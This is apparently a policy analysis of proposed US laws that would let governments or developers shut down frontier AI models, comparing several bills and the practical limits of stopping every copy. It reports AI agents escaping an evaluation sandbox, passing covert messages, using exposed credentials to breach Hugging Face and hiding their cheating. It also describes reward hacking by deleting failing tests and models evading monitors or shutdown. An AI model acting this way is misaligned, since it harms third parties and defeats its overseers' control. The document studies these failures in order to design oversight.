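To be covered, a company must also operate the system, offer it to third parties through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test exempts every new model. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer would owe no duties for it until January 2027 at the earliest, when a successor might have replaced it. DHS would probably argue that revenue from a company's earlier models counts too.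 SB 53 avoids the problem because its test is based on the whole company's revenue.

A developer that only publishes weights would probably not be covered, because it doesn't run a hosted service. A cloud company that sells access to the same weights could be covered if it earned enough from them. This puts the duty on a company that can carry out a shutdown, but it leaves out the copies people run themselves.

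CISA could change much of this. It would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after, considering what the systems can do and how developers release their weights. The figures in the statute might therefore last only three months. Annual updates are a sensible answer to Kaplan's point, but the bill limits CISA so little that it could extend the law to much smaller companies or exempt large ones.

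### What would count as an incident?

A company would have to report a covered incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it. The bill covers four kinds of incident: sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down; unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage; a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario". An event counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

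Only one of the AI Kill Switch Act's four kinds of covered incident requires any harm. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would qualify even if no one yet knew what the copy would do. SB 53 has the opposite problem, since it counts a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

However, the definition of loss of control is too broad. It covers any scenario in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives examples, such as a system that defies instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a shutdown mechanism or gains access to its own weights. But it introduces them with "including", which normally means the list is not complete.

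A coding agent asked to fix a bug might delete the failing test and report success. This fits the definition because the agent pursued a passing test when its operator wanted working software. Developers call this reward hacking, and it is a familiar nuisance. If a popular model handled 50 million tasks a day and did something similar in one task per million, its developer would have to send DHS about 18,000 reports a year. CISA's staff would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

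A court might read the definition more narrowly, since Congress was plainly thinking of emergencies. An ordinary mistake, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a drug, probably isn't the pursuit of a goal. But separating mistakes from unintended goals requires knowing what goal, if any, the model was pursuing, and developers often can't determine that with confidence. CISA may not be able to solve the problem either. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would decide which incidents the law covers, but the bill's text lets CISA update only the definitions of covered companies and covered systems.

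### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On the most natural reading of its text, the bill would not have applied to that incident, although according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it "addresses the problems" behind it.

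The breach happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explained in July that it had turned off safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The models worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access and could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally.

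OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how that isolation failed. Agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory and exploit its flaws to reach the internet. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began looking for the answers elsewhere. On July 10 an agent found exposed passwords for Hugging Face accounts. The next day agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they eventually reached 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

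The exclusion for structured testing is the main obstacle to applying the bill. ExploitGym was a structured test, and the agents were still trying to pass it when they attacked Hugging Face. DHS could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test, so what happened on them occurred "outside" it. That argument is reasonable and works well for red-teaming, which the bill defines as requiring a controlled environment, but it is weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. A company fighting a shutdown order would have a good chance of persuading a court that Congress had excluded such incidents.

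The bill's limit to systems offered to third parties is less clearly an obstacle. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model OpenAI never intended to release, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to others. But the text applies that condition to the company, so a company that qualifies because of one product must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity," which could include a model it uses only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

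Even without these two obstacles, DHS would need to show that the incident fit one of the four kinds. Nobody has reported deaths or $100 million in losses. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the models tried to hide their cheating and coordination, which could count as concealment if they were hiding from a monitoring mechanism. Loss of control is harder to prove than it looks, because OpenAI had asked the agents to solve ExploitGym and its July statement described them as "hyperfocused" on doing so. Their goal was arguably the intended one, even if their methods were not. The definition might therefore miss one of the most serious AI security incidents so far, even though it could cover a deleted software test.

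A definition based on conduct would avoid both errors. A statute could require a report whenever a model, without authorization, gains access to a computer or credentials, disables or evades monitoring, or copies its own weights. It could exempt events that stayed inside a test environment, so researchers could keep provoking bad behavior in simulations without reporting each incident to DHS. The exemption would end if the model affected a system the testers had no permission to use.

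The incident also gives reason to doubt that requiring an off-switch would have helped, because OpenAI already had one. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs on July 19, the day a security alert led it to investigate, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model. But Axios reported that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A duty to maintain a switch would not have required them to decide differently.

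Two other duties might have helped more. One is to stop a test when specified warning signs appear, such as a model reaching the internet from an environment that is supposed to be offline. The first known case was on May 26, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The other is to file the 15-day report. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, during training runs, which are not obviously "structured testing". If the bill had been law and covered the model, DHS might have received a report by mid-June. But OpenAI could have argued that it wasn't yet "aware" of an incident, because the people who noticed the activity didn't grasp its significance and the managers who later handled the security response didn't know about it.

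The sponsors also claim in their press release that the bill addresses the problems with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to restrict. This claim is doubtful too. The government was concerned that people could get around Fable's safeguards, but such a weakness isn't a covered incident until something happens because of it. DHS can't issue an order merely because a model poses a credible risk. The bill also leaves the Commerce Department free to use export law again.

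### Banning models that can resist shutdown

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would regulate what models are able to do. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company run a model that might resist being stopped, as long as the company can stop it. By contrast, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists "subverting shutdown commands" as a dangerous capability. A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the removal of that capability, and developers could not resume advanced AI development until the agency had set up rules and a review process.

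Superintelligence would be permanently illegal, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. People who tried to get around the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

The sponsors have good reason to worry about a switch that a model can disable. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a cluster inside the company's own research network, and a model with that kind of access could interfere with the software meant to stop it. But a ban on the ability to disable the switch would be very hard to apply. Any model skilled enough at hacking could probably subvert some shutdown systems, so removing that ability could remove most of its cybersecurity skill, including what defenders want. A regulator could more easily test whether a model resists shutdown in a range of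 realistic trials. These would measure its behavior rather than its ability, although a model might behave well only because it recognized the trial.

The definition of superintelligence is also much broader than the word suggests. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, AI that is about as capable as people across most tasks. If it does, the ban might apply to a product already on sale. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave Astra on the market and require OpenAI to be able to turn it off.

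### Is a mandate worth having?

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport, and that some systems may resist human intervention. Moran presents the bill as stewardship that lets AI keep advancing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill on the grounds that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that control could be good for business, because customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can stop them.

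Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, doubts that the mandate would help in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he describes the OpenAI agents as a system that did what it was told and found security flaws along the way. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The timeline of the Hugging Face breach supports this, because Hugging Face had already detected and contained the attack by the time OpenAI connected its own investigation to it. A 15-day reporting window would be far too slow for an attack like that, though the company could still act fast enough if it used the switch itself.

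Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop trying to do better. A weak standard does carry this risk, and the bill's lack of a deadline or a drill makes it worse. But developers currently have no legal minimum to meet, and companies with better controls could still advertise them. A demanding test that regulators updated every year would do more to prevent complacency than a written list of four capabilities.

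Thierer's comparison with commercial drones is less convincing. He argues that years of approvals and paperwork held American drone companies back while China came to dominate the market, and that Chinese AI developers would similarly benefit because American law doesn't govern them. But the AI Kill Switch Act requires no approval before release. Companies would mostly pay for monitoring, spare capacity and engineers' time, a modest burden for a business with at least $500 million in revenue. A Chinese company that sold a hosted model to Americans could also fall under the bill, although DHS might struggle to enforce an order against servers in China.

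Thierer calls a mandated kill switch over an information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and better drafting of the off-switch cannot answer that part of the criticism. Congress could reduce the danger by separating the bill's two main ideas. It could require developers to build the switch, test it every year and use it when defined warning signs appear, and put the government's power to order a shutdown in a different law with stricter conditions.

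## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

Section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier model before it had harmed anyone. Anthropic, whose models the Commerce Department restricted in June, has circulated a draft bill that would require the department to persuade a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder to shut a model down by mistake or out of spite, but also harder to act in time.

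Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 in July 2026. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. LawAI called the bill's discussion draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but wanted somewhat stronger federal powers.

### The secretary's emergency orders

The secretary could issue an emergency order after finding that a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development, deployment and internal use, so an order could stop a training run or a model that only the company's own staff use. The secretary could also take steps much narrower than a shutdown, such as blocking certain users, forbidding one kind of use, or restricting the model only until the developer installed specified safeguards. In June, such an order could have required Anthropic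 to fix Fable's safeguards without mentioning anyone's nationality.

Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't evade it by distilling the suspended model into a new one. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them get around it. Someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded an open-weight model could probably keep running it.

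The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer must first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too immediate to allow them, but must explain why in writing. A final order requires a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

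Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it.

A developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the hearing offers limited protection against a secretary who has already made up their mind.

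Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison, which would probably worry executives at a very rich company more than the fine.

### What counts as imminent?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

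- giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording is ambiguous because a risk can be present long before any harm is close. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the risk arguably exists from the day of release. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the secretary could act on any serious warning. But a court might assume that Congress meant the word to narrow the secretary's power, and so require the disaster itself to be near.

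If an attacker needed six months to make a biological weapon with a model's help, suspending the model in the first week would do the most good. But a law that required imminent harm could prevent such an early suspension, because the harm would not yet be imminent in the ordinary sense. Congress could avoid this problem by allowing suspension when waiting would make the harm much harder to prevent.

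The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations also leaves out many capable models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, judging by what Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in December. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the secretary couldn't use this power on a model below it, however dangerous the model proved. This is a serious flaw in an emergency law, and Congress could fix it by letting the secretary name a model based on its capabilities.

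### Up to 45 days without a judge

A company could sue only after a final order, and could not ask a court to review the evidence for a provisional one. The federal district court in Washington would hear the case and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The court would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, but the order would stay in force unless the judge paused it.

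The secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence to a judge. The June restriction on Anthropic was shorter than that, at 18 days. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but a company that lost its main product for six weeks might already have made major concessions.

Courts could still hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A company that accused the secretary of using one particular order to punish its political views might not qualify for this exception. A federal judge has already found that Pentagon officials punished Anthropic for its criticism, so drafters should take the risk of political retaliation seriously. Publicity offers some protection, but less than it could, because the secretary would have to publish only final orders,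 with redactions. Provisional orders would only have to be sent to four congressional committees, within three days.

An exclusivity clause would make section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials tried another way, the developer could sue at once.

However, whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the restriction. The June letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China. Officials who gave that reason again, or who cited a security risk that wasn't imminent, could argue that the clause didn't apply. A court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but that would take time. A clause covering any restriction based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid.

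### Who would supply the evidence?

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The verifier would see unredacted records, talk to staff and examine the company's systems, including models it uses only internally. It would report at least every six months.

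If a verifier determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the secretary within 72 hours. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as a referral "for consideration", so the secretary would not have to act on it. The 72 hours run from the verifier's determination, so a verifier that took three weeks to reach one could still meet the deadline.

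The developer would choose its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to keep the client happy. The bill tries to offset this through licensing. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would be held accountable mainly by the threat of losing their license.

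Section 8 has no delayed start date, so the secretary could also issue orders from the day of enactment, before any verifiers were in place. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable license to hire a verifier. Until then, the secretary would depend on government testers, company reports and tips from competitors, much as in June.

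If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the bill requires the department to apply them before making the finding for a final order. But section 8 doesn't require the secretary to publish any methods, so the department could avoid this step by publishing none.

### Anthropic's June proposal and October draft

Two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive called for the government to have the power to block models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. An outside body would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky.

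Amodei added that there must be protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but the essay doesn't describe what form that protection should take. Anthropic's summary of its accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed fines that would be based on a developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

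On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

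Anthropic's draft bill would be hard for the government to use. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. In his June essay, Amodei had asked only whether a risk was unacceptable. By October, the company's draft required the risk to be imminent, even though OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime.

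Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said Anthropic's leaked draft bill made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter roundup of reactions, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, includes Calvin's fuller argument. He objects that the judge must weigh the harm of blocking a model but isn't told to weigh the harm of leaving it on, and that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

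The requirement to rule out alternatives is probably the bigger obstacle. A judge who has just heard evidence of a $1 billion risk will think about the public without being told to. But a developer can nearly always offer an alternative, such as a new filter, and the government would then have to prove that an untried safeguard would fail.

Critics also attacked the draft's provisions on evidence. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering developers "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but if the developer had picked a lenient one, the department might never receive the report it needed to take to court.

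Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft's aim, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, and that a court could act quickly in an emergency, as courts do over workplace dangers. But he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the company was working on requirements for evaluators and would rewrite the clause overriding state laws. Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and answers that the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

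Bullock, who prefers the FRONTIER Act, gives the best reason for Anthropic's caution. He points out that emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit them.

Yet the draft may not give Anthropic much protection from that kind of abuse. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls, which the Commerce Department administers, and the reported ban on suspending models applies only to agencies other than Commerce. A commerce secretary who expected to lose in court could apparently just send another letter like the one in June.

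### Four designs compared

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's June essay | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Secretary of commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government; no agency named | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A covered incident that has already occurred |
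| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Evidence that persuades a judge who owes the department no deference | Third-party assessment; no standard of proof | DHS's own determination, after consulting two other agencies |
| Speed | Takes effect when the developer receives the order | Takes effect after the judge rules | Before or after release; no deadline | Company must obey while it appeals |
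| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Whatever the judge orders | Not specified | No expiry date |
| Review | Hearing on request; court review only after a final order | The judge decides before the model goes off | Protection against favoritism; no procedure | DHS reconsiders on request; federal appeals court |
| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison | Contempt of court, as with any court order | Fines tied to global revenue, in Anthropic's framework | Up to $20 million a day |

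### A warning before any harm

Suppose a company has been selling access to a hosted model for a month, and the model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. An outside evaluator finds a way around its safeguards that lets people with no training in biology get unpublished information that would help them make a biological weapon. Nobody seems to have used this method yet. The company thinks the evaluator is exaggerating, promises a fix in three weeks and refuses to restrict the model until then.

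Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to refer the case within 72 hours, and the secretary could issue a provisional order the same day if there was no time for notice. The order could cover only questions about biology, which would leave most customers unaffected. The developer could argue that the risk wasn't yet imminent but would have to comply in the meantime.

Amodei's proposal would allow action too, because biological weapons are one of the four risks, the evidence comes from a third party, and the danger doesn't need to be imminent. The government could reverse the release if Congress had by then decided which agency would do it and how.

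Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge for an order but might not get one. The developer would tell the judge that nobody is known to be planning an attack and that its three-week fix is a reasonable alternative. A judge who found the evaluator convincing might still halt the model. People could keep using it until the judge ruled.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could not order anything, because no covered incident has occurred. It would have that power if the evaluator had instead found the model hiding its actions from a monitor during ordinary use, since the Act counts concealment as an incident.

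The outcome also depends on how much computing the developer used. If the developer had used 8 × 10^25 operations on this model, the FRONTIER Act would not cover it either, but Anthropic's June framework would, because its threshold was 10^25.

### Acting too late and acting wrongly

No AI incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could still be met, because they cover harm that might happen. Officials would therefore be acting on estimates, and would sometimes be wrong.

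A rough calculation shows how much evidence an order should need. Suppose that suspending the model in the scenario costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, or $420 million over three weeks, and that leaving it on leads to a $10 billion disaster if the warning is right. A three-week suspension is worthwhile if the probability that the warning is right, multiplied by $10 billion, is more than $420 million, so the probability must be above 4.2%. For a $1 billion disaster, it would have to be above 42%.

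A judge who wanted proof that the $10 billion disaster was more likely than not would therefore refuse many orders that were worth making. A quick check would justify acting on even weaker evidence. If officials could establish within three days whether the warning was right, a false alarm would cost only $60 million. Suspending the model first and checking afterwards is then worthwhile when:

p × $10 billion > p × $420 million + (1 − p) × $60 million

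This holds for any p above about 0.6%. The calculation supports making the first order easy to issue and later ones harder, as the FRONTIER Act does, although 45 days is far longer than most checks should take.

It also assumes that the official estimates p honestly. A secretary with a grudge could claim that almost any powerful model has a 5% chance of causing disaster, and the developer would struggle to disprove it. A low standard of proof is sensible for preventing catastrophes but easy to abuse, so the main safeguards have to be time limits and quick access to a judge.

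Of the three designs in bill form, the FRONTIER Act guards best against acting too late. Its written findings and expiry dates also give some protection against wrongful orders, but its delay of court review is hard to justify. Anthropic's draft has the procedure that guards best against a wrongful order, but it carries a high risk of acting too late. The AI Kill Switch Act allows a fast response once an incident has occurred, but it does nothing about a warning like the one in the scenario, and a wrongful order under it could last indefinitely. Amodei's essay recognizes both dangers but does not settle how to balance them.

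The workplace safety law that Cimino mentioned suggests a way to act quickly while still requiring a judge's approval. The labor secretary can ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger, and the court can issue a temporary order of up to five days without first notifying the employer. Anthropic's draft would be much stronger if it let a judge grant a similar order on modest evidence and saved the demanding test for longer suspensions. The FRONTIER Act could achieve much the same result by letting a developer challenge a provisional order in court within a week. The model would stay off while the judge examined the evidence, so the change would reduce safety only slightly.

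Politics can also lead a secretary to ignore a verifier's warning, as might happen if a company's executives were friends of the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sign up to receive verifiers' referrals, but they couldn't order a shutdown, and the secretary's regular reports to Congress would cover the orders issued but not the refused referrals. Under workplace law, if the labor secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court over an imminent danger, a worker at risk can ask a judge to compel the secretary to act. Congress could give verifiers the same right, or at least require the secretary to explain each refusal in writing.

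## Would a legally required shutdown work?

A shutdown law would work only if four conditions held in an emergency. Someone would have to notice the problem in time and be willing to act. The shutdown would have to reach every running copy of the model and do less harm than leaving it running. Developers can already switch off models they host themselves, as Anthropic did in June in under seven hours. The other conditions are harder to meet.

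For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, using a protocol fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since a system stopped early may never cause a recorded incident. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly the legal authority to intervene for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. A law that only requires a switch would therefore help more with agents than with, say, a chatbot that spreads false information.

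### Noticing in time

In stock trading, US law already requires automated limits on software that acts too fast for people to supervise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that give customers this access.

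A broker must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access. Some must block orders before they reach the market if they would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or if their price, size or duplication of earlier orders suggests a mistake. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply. The SEC's rule sets the kinds of control but lets each firm choose reasonable limits.

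Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed stocks, showed how a firm can fail under such a rule. On August 1, 2012, when the rule had applied to Knight for about a year, the firm's software sent millions of unintended orders over 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The cause was old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The code split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new software, and nobody checked. The new software reused the setting that had activated the old code. When customers' orders arrived with that setting switched on, the missed server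 ran the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

Knight had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. Once trading began, the unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. They reached about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

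AI developers could make some limits trigger an automatic stop, which Knight failed to do. An agent might pause if it used a password nobody had given it or started more copies of itself than its task allowed. These events are easy to count, but many other harms aren't, such as an agent giving slightly wrong advice to thousands of people. For those, a company would still need people to investigate complaints and check samples of the model's work.

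False alarms can also trigger automatic stops. If a company runs one million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will interrupt 1,000 harmless tasks daily. That may be tolerable if each alarm pauses one agent, but not if each alarm shuts down the whole model. The automatic response should therefore be narrow, and a person should decide whether to shut down the model.

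### Being willing to act

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and the firm had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market."

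People can hesitate to stop a machine even when the danger is obvious and the switch is within reach. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and doing so is usually safe.

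An engineer at an AI company has a much harder decision. The warning may be ambiguous, and stopping the model loses money immediately. If a model earns $100 million a day, stopping it for an hour over a false alarm costs the company about $4.2 million. If the alarm was real, stopping the model prevents the disaster, and nobody can prove that the engineer was right. Two weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, its staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity.

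A law could change these incentives by making shutdown the default. Once a specified warning sign appeared, the company would have to stop the affected system unless a named executive gave a written reason to continue. An on-call engineer who stopped the system would then be following procedure, and the executive would have to answer for any decision to keep it running. The company would also need someone authorized to make that decision on duty at night and on weekends.

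Customers may be more willing than developers to stop a system that is damaging their own business. Some companies already ask AI vendors for contract terms that let them intervene, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. But Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed for the article, pointed out that large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI feature in software they already use. A contractual right to stop an AI system doesn't help much if the customer doesn't know the system is running.

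### Reaching every copy

The reach of a shutdown depends mainly on who controls the computers.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What might keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Programs and payments that agents have already started elsewhere |
| A cloud provider's service | The cloud provider, and the developer if its contract and software allow | Customized copies missing from the provider's records |
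| Servers running stolen weights | The servers' owner, if investigators can identify them | Copies on hidden servers or in uncooperative countries |
| Servers running downloaded open weights | Each user who runs a copy | Copies whose users refuse to stop or never hear of the order |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward when all copies of an AI system are in data centers. But it warns that tracking down copies on consumer hardware, or on a network of hijacked computers, could be effectively impossible.

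Even in data centers, stopping a model is only part of stopping an agent. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has scheduled 300 payments for the next morning. Halting the model prevents new orders, but the bank will still make the payments unless someone cancels them. The company needs a list of the accounts and passwords each agent can use so it can revoke them together. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it, and emergency authority over the infrastructure it runs on. That would put duties on cloud providers as well as developers.

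A developer whose model weights are stolen may not know how many copies exist. If a developer shares weights with a few trusted partners and one partner leaks them, the authorities might stop the leak from spreading. But *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies. A shutdown order to the developer would not stop whoever has the weights from using them, so for these copies the useful legal duty is to keep the weights secure beforehand.

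Open-weight models are a much larger gap, because American companies already use them widely. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned in a report on Chinese open-weight models that a company can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their main concern is dependence on China, but the same practices would thwart a shutdown order for any open-weight model, including an American one.

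IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes US companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them powers its assistant for guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so no vendor could cut off their access. The US government could order Airbnb to stop using Qwen, if it had the legal authority, because it knows that Airbnb uses it. It would have had more trouble with Anysphere, because the public learned that the company's Composer 2 coding model was built on a model from China's Moonshot AI only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

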